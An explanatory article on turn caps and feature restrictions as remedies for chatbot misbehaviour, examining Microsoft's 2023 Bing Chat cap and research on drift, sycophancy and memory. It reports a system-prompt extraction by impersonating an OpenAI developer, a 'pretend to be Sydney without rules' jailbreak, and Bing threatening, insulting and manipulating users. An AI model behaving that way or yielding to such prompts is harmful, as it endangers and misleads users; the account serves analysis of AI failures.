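# Conversation length caps and feature restrictions as remedies for chatbot misbehaviour

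## What a limit on a chatbot changes and what it leaves alone

A conversation length cap limits how long a person can talk with a chatbot before having to start a new conversation or stop for the day. A feature restriction removes one way of using the chatbot, for everyone or for one group of users. Companies have used both when a chatbot already in public use misbehaved. In February 2023, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge* a cap of five exchanges per conversation with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. In November 2025, Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, ended open-ended conversation for minors. Some laws now require similar limits.

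Length caps and feature restrictions change the product but can leave the language model, the trained system that writes the replies, unchanged. How much a limit helps therefore depends on how much of the misbehaviour came from the circumstances it removes. Judging that requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a reply.

### From a message to a reply

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these before the public uses the chatbot, and an ordinary conversation does not alter them. The context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers, does change from one reply to the next.

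When a user sends a chatbot a first message, the maker's software puts together a context. It begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how the chatbot should behave. Stored facts about the user or retrieved documents may follow, and the user's message comes last. The model uses its weights and this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

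When the user types a second message, the software assembles the whole input again, because nothing inside the model has carried over: the system prompt, the first message, the first reply and the new message. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a second joke to follow on from a first has to send the first one back with the new request. OpenAI can also store the conversation for the developer, but it still bills all the earlier text as input at every turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply). Anthropic describes the same cycle for its Claude models in *Context windows* and adds that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the model reads a strange reply from turn six at turn seven.

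A model's context has a maximum size, up to a million tokens on current Claude models. As a conversation approaches that maximum, a chat application may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, well before it is full.

In shorthand, the chatbot's behaviour is

P(reply | weights, context)

which reads "the probability of a given reply, given the weights and the context". At turn *t* the context is

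system prompt + remembered material + all earlier messages and replies + message *t*.

If each session is capped at five turns, the model never reads a context with more than four earlier exchanges. A session here is one conversation, from its first message until the software clears the history. Shorter contexts remain available, and the model is as likely to give any particular reply to them as it was before. If the model's weights give a threatening reply a 2% chance after a certain forty-turn quarrel, the cap doesn't change that probability, but users can no longer build up the quarrel one turn at a time.

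Users may still be able to recreate a long conversation under a turn cap. The cap counts messages regardless of their length, so a user can paste in the transcript of an old conversation. The model then receives nearly the same words, although as text from the user rather than as its own replies. A cap reduces the range of contexts that people reach in ordinary use, but it does not make the others impossible to reach.

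### The kinds of limit, and retraining

Makers have more than turn caps to choose from.

| Kind of limit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Turn cap | Sets a maximum number of turns per session or per day |
| Time cap | Sets a maximum amount of chat time per day |
| Feature restriction | Removes a way of using the chatbot, such as free conversation with a character |
| Exclusion of a user group | Bars certain people, usually minors, from the chatbot or from part of it |
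| Reminder | Inserts a message that suggests a break to the user or repeats the model's instructions to the model |
| Conversation ended by the model | Lets the model close a session, so that the user has to open a new one |

Only some of these limits affect the context. A cap on turns per session does, because the software clears the history when the session ends and the next reply starts from a fresh context. A time cap may not, since a user allowed an hour a day can continue one conversation for weeks, and the context keeps growing unless the maker also clears it each night. Excluding a group of users doesn't change the input the model receives from the remaining users, or how it would answer the excluded users if they got back in.

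Reminders also differ in whether they enter the model's context. An instruction repeated to the model does, but an on-screen notice suggesting that the user take a break may not. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the repeated instruction on simulated characters and found that they reduced persona drift (the gradual slide away from an assigned character over a conversation) but did not eliminate it.

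Retraining changes the model's weights, so that the same context yields different probabilities. Leins and colleagues divide the known remedies for drift into those that retrain or rebuild the model and those that add to the prompt, and they note that most research groups in their field lack the computing power for retraining. A chatbot's maker has that power, but it still has to collect examples of the fault, run the training and check that the new weights have not broken something else. Microsoft's cap, by contrast, took effect the day it was announced.

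*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) shows what retraining can achieve, using a method for models that handle images as well as text. The paper scores the safety of every reply in conversations of up to ten turns and records the first turn at which the score falls below a threshold. On some test sets, more than half of the conversations with the original model failed before the tenth turn. After the training, failures came later or did not occur within the ten turns. A five-turn cap on the original model would have been a much cruder remedy, because it would have prevented every failure from turn six onward but none of the earlier ones.

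### When a cap helps: a worked example

How much a turn cap achieves depends on how likely each turn is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and above all on whether that likelihood changes as the conversation gets longer.

A user might exchange 50 turns with a chatbot in a day, either in one long session or, under a cap, in ten sessions of five. If the failure rate is a constant 0.1% per turn, the cap does not change the expected number of failures (the average over many such days), which is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 for the single session and 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.05 for the ten short ones.

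If the rate is instead 0.01% times the turn number, it is 0.01% on the first turn, 0.1% on the tenth and 0.5% on the fiftieth. A 50-turn session then has 0.0001 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 0.1275 expected failures. Ten five-turn sessions have 10 × 0.0001 × (1 + 2 + … + 5) = 0.015, so the cap removes 88% of the expected failures. If the rate is *a* times the turn number and the user divides *N* turns into sessions of *k*, the expected number of failures is *aN*(*k* + 1)/2, so halving the session length roughly halves the failures.

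A cap therefore helps greatly against failures that build up over a conversation, but hardly at all against those that can occur at any turn. Two other patterns also need considering, because a real chatbot's failures need not increase steadily with conversation length.

| Failure rate per turn (illustrative) | One session of 50 turns | Ten sessions of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
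| 0.01% × turn number | 0.1275 | 0.015 |
| 0.01% × turn number up to turn 10, then level at 0.1% | 0.0455 | 0.015 |
| 0.5% on the first turn, zero afterwards | 0.005 | 0.05 |

*Drift No More?* (2025) gives some support to the levelling-off in the third row, since drift in its experiments settled at a finite level. A cap still helps in that case, but by a factor of three, compared with more than eight for the straight line. In the last row, where the risk is in the opening turn, a cap does harm because every reset repeats that risk, and ten short sessions produce ten times the failures of one long one.

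Each of these shapes has some counterpart in measurements. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight language models a task modelled on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the model chose to wait or to take the smaller reward, which counted as failure. Over 84,540 runs, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat failure rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the beginning, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second rise late in the run. Across all models, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step and 17.6% by the end, so about a third of all failures happened before any history had built up.

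These curves can't be applied directly to a consumer chatbot, because the models are mostly small or old and they were choosing between two fixed sentences, not holding a conversation. The researchers also gave the models different characters to play, and a model playing a child had odds of failing at any given step 8.65 times those of a model playing an adult. Runs with failure-prone characters tend to fail early and drop out, so part of the fall in the failure rate after the first steps may reflect which runs remain rather than any change within a run. Still, the experiment shows that the failure rate can follow different patterns in different models on the same task, so a maker's assumption that length is the cause may hold for one model but not for its successor.

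The example also assumes that the user's total stays at 50 turns. Real users sometimes give up when they hit a cap, so they use the chatbot less and see fewer failures even if the failure rate per turn is constant. A time cap would also have this effect, so the drop in failures is not evidence that conversation length was the problem.

### What a reset leaves behind

The arithmetic assumed that each new session starts at turn one in every respect. In the formula for the context, a reset deletes the earlier messages and replies but not the remembered material. When Microsoft imposed its cap, it described the end of a session as the point where "context needs to be cleared", which was accurate for a product that began each conversation from nothing, but many chatbots no longer work that way. OpenAI dates the first version of memory in ChatGPT, a list of saved facts, to 2024, and has since built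 a system that carries context forward from past chats.

ChatGPT can now draw that context from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected applications such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. The nearest thing to a full reset is a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" before it starts, which neither uses existing memories nor creates new ones.

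Resetting a conversation is less effective when a chatbot has memory, because what caused the trouble in a long conversation may survive in condensed form. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each, and then tested how readily five models would side with each student in a personal dispute. They compared answers given with no history, with the full conversation, and with only a short profile drawn from it. The profile was associated with the largest increases in undue agreement for three models: 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout was affected by the full conversation but not the profile, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. For some models, then, clearing the conversation but keeping the profile would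 have left the stronger influence in place.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored memories placed in the system prompt, where many deployed assistants put them. Half of the models failed at least 97% of the items designed to draw out agreement with a belief in the user's stored profile. That figure greatly overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for items that models fail and counted an item as failed if one answer in three was bad. Switching the memories off substantially reduced failures without any change to the weights. When the researchers placed the same questions at the end of longer conversations, the failure rate stayed close to the first-turn rate. Failures that come from memory therefore behave like the constant rate in the worked example, which a turn cap cannot reduce. Memory can also make models less safe on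 plainly harmful requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless memories raised the share of unsafe answers by 15.8% to 243.7% compared with the same models without memory.

In the example, stored memories make a cap less effective. Let the failure rate again be 0.01% times the turn number, but suppose that memories make every session begin as though 20 turns had already passed. Ten sessions of five turns then give 0.115 expected failures instead of 0.015, and one session of 50 turns gives 0.2275. The cap still cuts expected failures by about half, but without memory it cut them by a factor of 8.5.

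A maker could restore the full reset by switching memory off, but would lose the benefits of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed on only memories that closely matched the question. At its strictest setting, undue agreement fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a memory the user needed rose from 20% to 97%. Forgetting can also be unsafe, because a request that looks innocent by itself may be alarming in light of what the same person wrote before. For this reason, OpenAI in May 2026 described short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A cap that clears everything after five turns also clears those warning signs.

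### Two questions for any limit

The choice of a limit implies something about the cause of the misbehaviour. A cap on turns per session makes sense if the accumulated conversation is to blame. Microsoft had said as much days before its cap, when it wrote that Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into an unsuitable tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Barring minors implies that the same replies are tolerable when an adult receives them, and a break reminder implies that the problem is the amount of use. These inferences are weak on their own, because companies also choose a limit because it is quick, because a regulator wants it or because few customers will mind. The choice is evidence of what the company believed, or wanted to be seen to believe, and one has to check it against the record of when the failures occurred.

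If the maker lifted the limit without changing the weights, the system prompt or the stored memories, the formula implies that users could reach the old contexts again, and each would produce the same replies at the same rate as before. In practice, makers often replace the model while a limit is in force. If a company then raises its cap and nothing bad happens, the new weights may be better or the cap may never have been necessary, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

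## Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on technology from OpenAI, could search the web and use what it found to answer in conversation. At first only people from a waiting list could try it, and within days some of them were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

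### From the launch to the cap

Users extracted the chatbot's system prompt early on. In *Bing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduces a version that Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking for "the full Sydney document". Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. The document required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and said that the rules were confidential and that the model's own knowledge stopped at some point in 2021. Language models sometimes invent such documents, but Willison took this one seriously because other people had obtained much the same text by other methods. Von Hagen tweeted about the rules.

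On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where the new *Avatar* film was showing and ended up arguing with it about what year it was. When another user, yaosio, pointed out that the chatbot had no record of their previous conversation, it responded with paragraphs of apparent despair. When von Hagen asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it described him as a potential threat and warned that it might report him to the authorities.

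The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, told The Ringer (2023) that he had been seeing screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits. He spent roughly two hours with it himself. The chatbot described dark fantasies, declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. The *Times* published his article on 16 February with a transcript of about 10,000 words.

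Microsoft publicly diagnosed the chatbot's problems in a 15 February post on the first week of testing, before readers had seen the Roose transcript. The post was mostly cheerful and reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the new answers were positive. Two days later, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 turns per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context.

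### Microsoft's diagnosis and the number five

Microsoft gave two reasons for the bad replies it had seen in sessions of 15 or more questions. In a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also sometimes mirrored the user's tone, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. The company expected most users never to encounter this mirroring, because it took "a lot of prompting". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described something close to a mixture of the two problems when he spoke of a "hallucinatory path" (Mollman, 2023).

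In the post, Microsoft said it was considering a tool that would let users refresh the context or start from scratch to address confusion, and was looking at giving them finer control to address mirroring. The cap forced users to start from scratch after five turns. It does less about mirroring, since a hostile opening message can get a hostile reply. A cap prevents mirroring only if provoking the chatbot takes more than five turns, as Microsoft's remark about "a lot of prompting" implies it usually would.

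Microsoft set the cap at five turns, a third of the 15 questions at which it had said the trouble began. If failures began only at the fifteenth question, a cap of 14 would have prevented all of them and annoyed far fewer people. If the failure rate instead rises in proportion to the turn number, as in the worked example above, a cap of five cuts expected failures by a factor of 2.5 compared with a cap of 14, over the same total number of turns. A gradual rise would make the lower cap easy to defend, but Microsoft's announcement justified it by usage, saying that the "vast majority" of people found their answers within five turns. The number could have been a generous safety margin, a commercial convenience or a response to trouble in shorter sessions that the company had not mentioned.

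Microsoft wrote that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but that figure understates how many the five-turn cap would affect. If a question and its reply count as two messages, 50 messages is 25 turns, so the figure leaves out every conversation of six to 24 turns. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports a more useful figure from a Microsoft spokesperson: 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% had at least seven full turns, or at least 15 if Microsoft counted only users' messages, so either way the cap would have interrupted at least about one conversation in ten.

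The same two figures imply that between 1% and 10% of conversations reached 15 questions, the length Microsoft had flagged as risky, but they don't measure how often the chatbot failed. To show that length caused the misbehaviour, Microsoft would have had to publish how often the chatbot misbehaved at different points in a conversation, such as turns three, ten and twenty. Neither of its posts includes such data.

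### When the trouble began in the published conversations

The conversations that users published are a poor substitute for such data. People post the strange ones, so they can't show how often the chatbot failed. They can still test the narrower claim that the chatbot misbehaved only deep into a conversation, because a single clear failure on the first turn would refute it.

| Conversation | Where the trouble began | Part played by web search | Would a five-turn cap have stopped it? |
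|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel over the year | False answer on turn 2, open hostility on turn 8 or later | Unclear | The hostility, but not the error |
| Threat to von Hagen | Almost certainly turn 1 | Two searches came just before it | No |
| Despair over lost memory | Turn 3 of the five shown | None visible | No |
| Roose's two hours | Exact turn not recoverable | None reported | Probably, for the declarations of love |

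Curious_Evolver's quarrel with Bing is the case that best supports Microsoft's position. The user first asked about *Avatar*, which Bing took to mean the 2009 film. When the user specified the sequel, Bing replied that it had not come out yet. This error, on the second turn, may have arisen because the model's knowledge stopped in 2021 or because a search had returned an old page about the film's release date; Willison's excerpts don't show which. On the third turn, Bing correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023, but then insisted that the year was 2022.

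Willison quotes only highlights after that point, so only a minimum turn count is possible. The chatbot first accused the user of wasting its time in the fifth reply of his selection, which was the eighth turn at the earliest. Its final ultimatum, demanding an apology or a fresh conversation "with a better attitude", came on the twelfth turn or later. The hostility could therefore have begun before or after Microsoft's fifteenth question, but a five-turn cap would have ended the conversation before any of it.

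Mirroring explains this conversation badly, because the user was persistent but mild, writing messages such as "you are wrong trust me on this one" and even offering to talk through the reasons. The model's own accusations did build up over the quarrel. The last three replies that Willison quotes all contain the sentences "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good chatbot", and much of the text around them is the same. Each new accusation was generated from input that included the earlier ones. A reset can interrupt this kind of accumulation, although "confusion" about which question to answer is an odd description of it.

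Von Hagen's exchange, by contrast, did not follow a long session. He introduced himself by name, asked what the chatbot knew and honestly thought about him, and asked whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. The software ran two web searches, for "Marvin von Hagen" and for "Bing Chat". The reply mentioned his recent tweet about the rules, described him as a possible threat to the chatbot's "integrity and safety", and contained the sentence Willison used in his headline: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Willison doesn't give the turn number, but the reply begins "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction the leaked rules reserve for the beginning of a conversation.

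Von Hagen's message was arguably leading, since he brought up harm himself. But Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* describes another exchange in which he started by introducing himself and asking for an honest assessment, and the reply still called him "a threat to my security and privacy". The accusation seems to have come from the web pages, since without them the model could not have connected his name with the leak.

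Search can undermine any cap on conversation length. Clearing the context removes the conversation, but the next search can bring the same pages back, and every news story about Sydney gave the chatbot more pages to find. Soon after Willison's post appeared, a Twitter user gave the chatbot a link to it. In the exchange, which Willison reproduces, the chatbot ran one search and replied that Willison had made up the whole conversation for entertainment. Benj Edwards had reported something similar in Ars Technica on 14 February, under a headline about the chatbot losing its mind "when fed Ars Technica article"; Willison (2024) lists the article in *Notes from Bing Chat*. When a Tom's Hardware reporter asked about the bad publicity and the people who had "hacked" the chatbot, it talked about harming its enemies and suing news organisations.

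No search is visible in yaosio's conversation about memory. The user asked whether the chatbot could recall their previous session, and it replied, falsely, that it stored all its conversations. On the second turn it produced an empty box where the old conversation should have been. When the user pointed this out on the third, the reply turned into a string of sentences about not knowing what had happened or how to fix it. The user didn't ask how this felt until the fourth turn. The chatbot answered with a much longer passage about being sad and scared, and in its fifth reply it asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" If the screenshots start where the session started, as the opening question suggests, the whole exchange took exactly the five turns the cap would have allowed.

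Secondary accounts of Roose's conversation, which did more than any other to make the chatbot notorious, give the order of events but don't show at which turn the trouble began. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how users and chatbots build up stories together, describes a formal opening in which the chatbot introduced itself as the chat mode of Bing. The tone shifted quickly once Roose began asking questions that assumed the chatbot had emotions. It may therefore have begun to drift from Microsoft's intended manner early in the two-hour conversation, with the more extreme material coming later.

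*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a second language model, LLaMA-2, to estimate how complex the same conversation is at each point. After an ordinary opening, the estimate rises when Roose suggests that people who make inappropriate requests may be testing the chatbot, and again when the chatbot makes emotional declarations. The paper also records that Roose tried to change the subject from love and asked the chatbot to go back to searching. Yet its replies included "You're not happily married" and "Actually, you're in love with me", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* (2023) recalled. A model that only mirrored its user would have dropped the topic when he did. As in the quarrel over the year, the chatbot's own earlier replies made up a large part of its input.

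Willison offered a more mechanical explanation for the misbehaviour in long conversations, which was that Microsoft's rules had perhaps "scrolled out of the context window", leaving the model without its instructions. This could happen if the software discarded the oldest text first and did not protect the system prompt. Roose's transcript was long for the time. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* had to drop earlier turns from its analysis because the whole conversation did not fit into LLaMA-2's context. If Willison was right, a short cap was an effective fix, although keeping the rules permanently in the context would have been better. But his explanation can't account for von Hagen's first turn, because nothing had scrolled out of the context yet.

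### The ban on "feelings" and "Sydney"

The short conversations that went wrong, like Roose's long one, were about the chatbot itself: its rules, memory, reputation or emotions. Microsoft restricted that subject too, and at least part of the restriction was in force from 17 February, the first day of the cap. Willison noted it that day, and Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists a ban on discussing Bing AI among that day's changes. On 22 February, Bloomberg described the restriction as apparently new.

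Bloomberg's reporter found that mild questions could make the chatbot stop talking. She thanked it for being cheerful, and it answered politely and suggested some follow-up questions. She clicked on one of them, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" The chatbot replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation, and when she asked whether she had said something wrong, it returned several blank responses. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney as a pretend name, it ended the chat with "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

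Bing Chat itself suggested the forbidden question. Retraining the model to avoid the subject should have kept it out of the suggestions too, so a filter or an added instruction seems more likely. Microsoft did not explain what it had done. Its spokesperson said only that the company had updated the service several times and would keep tuning its "techniques and limits" during the preview.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had already encountered a mechanism that removed a Bing Chat reply from his screen but did not prevent the model from producing it. He asked the chatbot how it would take revenge if it had no rules, and it declined. He then told it to pretend to be Sydney, without any rules, and answer again. The model wrote several paragraphs, but a stock sentence saying it could not discuss the topic then replaced them.

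Unlike the cap, a ban on a topic works the same way on the first turn as on the fiftieth. It would have blocked yaosio's conversation and probably von Hagen's, which the cap would have let through. Microsoft wanted both measures, which is some evidence, though not strong, that it did not think length was the only cause of the misbehaviour. The company also had a plain interest in keeping its search engine from discussing its feelings with reporters. The ban did not help users who, like Curious_Evolver, wanted to know where a film was showing.

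### Complaints from November 2022

A few days after the cap, the researcher Gary Marcus publicised an older complaint that Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the company Nomic, had found on Microsoft's support forum. The thread, titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving" and dated 23 November 2022, was posted eleven weeks before the launch of the new Bing and one week before the release of ChatGPT. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*, Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in India and Indonesia at some point between November and January.

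The user, Deepa Gupta, wrote from India that the chatbot "became rude" after being compared with a robot called Sophia. Fortune (2023) reported that one of its replies was "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023) highlighted another, in which the chatbot called the user ignorant or stubborn and rejected any feedback. The tone closely resembles that of the quarrel over the year. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

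Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* treats the thread as evidence that the chatbot misbehaved after long conversations, which would support Microsoft's account. But Gupta's description is equally good evidence that a particular subject triggered the replies. The thread is a single user's report, and it doesn't establish that the November chatbot ran on the same model as the one Microsoft launched in February. It does weaken two explanations that were popular at the time. Press coverage of Sydney and the crowd of testers looking for something to post both came later, so neither can have provoked these replies.

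It also makes Microsoft's surprise harder to believe. In its first-week post, the company wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and that the only way to improve such a product was to have the public use it. The public in two countries had apparently been using it for weeks. When Fortune asked about Gupta's thread, Microsoft did not comment on it and pointed to a new post by Jordi Ribas, its vice president for search and artificial intelligence, who again blamed very long chat sessions for the inaccurate answers and unintended tone. It is not known whether anyone responsible for the chatbot had read the thread before February.

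### Misalignment or a story the model was continuing

The strongest reaction came from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 February, collected the worst examples of the chatbot's behaviour and judged them worse than anything users had coaxed out of ChatGPT. Its writer was surprised by how poor the fine-tuning seemed. Fine-tuning is the training that shapes a model's manner after it has learned to predict text. The post offered what it called a scary hypothesis: Bing might run on a larger and more capable model than ChatGPT, and failures of this sort might be harder to remove from such models. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, which its writer labelled mostly speculative, argued that the chatbot had built itself a suspicious character that Microsoft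 had not intended.

The LessWrong post was published two days before the cap was introduced, so it does not discuss it. If the post's argument is right, though, the cap seems a poor remedy, because the hostile character would still be in the weights and could appear whenever a context elicited it. Users and reporters would see it less often, which would reduce the pressure to fix it.

Many others thought it was a mistake to speak of a character with motives. Willison found the conversations alarming in a search engine, but he insisted that yaosio's conversation was "not an AI having an existential crisis". He thought the model was predicting what text should come next and had been trained on too much bad science fiction. Max Kreminski, a computer scientist at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg that chatbots like Bing produce statements that are statistically likely but not necessarily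 true. Holden Karnofsky's best guess, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. Karnofsky had written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and he answered "yes and no" to the question of whether these conversations were the first signs of them.

If the model was continuing a story, users had helped write it. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* finds that Roose consistently treated the chatbot as a person and that his questions introduced themes the chatbot then took up. For example, he asked whether some names it had given were real, which introduced the suspicion that they might not be.

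On both readings, the model produced hostile text because its weights made such text likely in certain contexts. The readings differ on how much those contexts excuse. If it takes two hours of leading questions to produce hostile text, the user is mostly responsible, and a cap that rules out two-hour sessions removes most of the problem. But Curious_Evolver was using the product as intended, to ask about cinema listings, and the chatbot's own mistake started the argument.

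The comparison with ChatGPT also suggests that users were not mainly to blame. Willison observed that people had been experimenting constantly with ChatGPT since its release at the end of November, yet it had produced nothing like the range of bizarre conversations that Bing produced in days. Both were text predictors, so the difference presumably lay in how the two companies had prepared their models. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human judgements of which replies were better, and the Sydney document led Willison to suspect that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead. He was guessing from outside the company, and a model can have both that training and written instructions. If he was right, though, further training could correct the fault, and the cap was a stopgap for the weeks until it did.

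Microsoft presented the cap roughly as a stopgap. It promised to explore raising the limits as feedback came in, and on 21 February it raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day. The cap was useful because Microsoft could apply it immediately, unlike retraining, and because it stopped conversations from getting as far as Roose's had. Willison thought it should help for the second reason. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reported that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said the company did not regret releasing the chatbot. The cap affected perhaps a tenth of conversations, which was a small inconvenience if it kept the chatbot online.

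Popular Science wrote that the cap would also make it much harder to get around the chatbot's safeguards with carefully built sequences of messages, as users had been doing. That is plausible for elaborate attempts, but von Hagen had needed one message to extract the rules and one more to receive a threat. Willison welcomed the cap, but in the same update he expected someone on Reddit to break through the new restrictions "pretty soon".

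## What happened as Microsoft raised the cap

Microsoft began to raise the five-turn cap after four days. By June 2023 it allowed conversations of 30 turns, twice the length at which it had said the chatbot's problems began. Hostile replies should have returned as the cap rose if length alone had caused them, but the outcome is hard to interpret because Microsoft was changing the rest of the product in the same weeks.

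### The schedule of increases

Microsoft announced the first increase on 21 February in a post titled *The new Bing and Edge*. It wrote that it had imposed the cap because of "a handful of cases" in which long sessions confused the model, and that it intended to bring back longer chats because testers wanted them. Microsoft raised the daily cap again on 24 February, according to Digital Trends (2023).

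Executives announced most of the later steps on Twitter. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, confirmed the rise to eight turns per session and said that only people "scraping or something" would now reach the daily limit (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023). On 6 March the session cap fell back to six by mistake. Parakhin apologised and added that things seemed to be "holding up fine" (OnMSFT, 2023).

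Yusuf Mehdi said the increase to ten turns reflected "steady progress with quality of experience" (Neowin, *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*, 2023). He announced 15 turns five days later (Neowin, 2023). The cap rose to 20 turns on 25 March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023). Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had tested that increase over a weekend and that everything seemed to be working well (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). The last increase raised the limits to 30 turns per session and 300 per day (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, 2023).

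| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Digital Trends |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | OnMSFT |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Neowin |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | Pureinfotech |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

Microsoft kept the session cap when it renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in November 2023. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported that Schechter told a user in January 2024 that the free version no longer had a daily limit. On 2 April, Microsoft (2024) removed the session and daily caps for businesses that paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365. People who signed in with a work account without this licence were still limited to 30 turns per chat in mid-2024, according to Microsoft's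 *Features in Copilot*.

Microsoft seems never to have announced the end of the session cap in the free version. The cap probably disappeared with the relaunch of Copilot on 1 October 2024 (Suleyman, 2024, *An AI companion for everyone*) or soon afterwards. On 26 October, a user called Chobitsu (2024, *Copilot*) wrote on a Microsoft forum that a recent update had removed the limit. Chobitsu had exchanged about 10,000 messages in one conversation, testing Copilot's boundaries and giving it a persona, before an error stopped it. The post described strange text that looked like other people's chats, but no hostility.

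### What else changed in the same weeks

After raising the cap to six turns and before raising it to eight, Microsoft let users choose a tone. Precise gave shorter answers suited to search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell in between. In the same release notes, Microsoft wrote that it had improved behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". This change addressed tone directly, but the company did not explain whether it had altered the weights, the system prompt or a filter. It also said that the old behaviours had constrained replies unnecessarily, so the update apparently loosened some restrictions as well.

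Microsoft also introduced a tagging system that week, which, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, helped the model distinguish the user's messages, material from web searches and its own replies. If the model confuses these, it may treat a sentence from a web page as something the user said, or answer its own earlier question. Tags should reduce such mistakes at any length, but especially in long sessions, where there is more to confuse. It is less clear that they would stop an escalating argument, since a model can correctly identify its earlier accusations as its own and still make more.

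gHacks took the rise to eight turns as a sign that the tagging was working. That is possible, but Microsoft had promised longer chats before the system appeared, and its executives were under pressure from users to deliver them. The increase shows that Microsoft was satisfied with the product, without showing which change had satisfied it.

When Microsoft raised the cap to 15 turns, it was also testing an optimisation that made replies in Balanced mode, the default, shorter and much faster, according to its *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023). Fifteen turns with these shorter replies would have put less text into the context than fifteen with the older ones. Microsoft also enlarged the context window in Creative mode, partly to allow longer conversations. A larger window would help if, as Simon Willison suspected, Microsoft's rules were dropping out of the context in long sessions.

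By April, the software sent the system prompt to the model with each new message, along with the "recent" conversation history and search results, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). Older turns could therefore drop out of the model's input while the rules in the system prompt remained. Microsoft did not say whether the software had worked that way in February.

It is harder to say when the model itself changed. The news that Bing ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, came in the same week as the increase to 15 turns (Endicott, 2023, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). GPT-4 may not have been new to Bing, because Microsoft had been examining it since late summer 2022 and had worked on its own version for months before the public release. But a company can update a model's weights without renaming the model, and Microsoft described making changes to the product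 every day.

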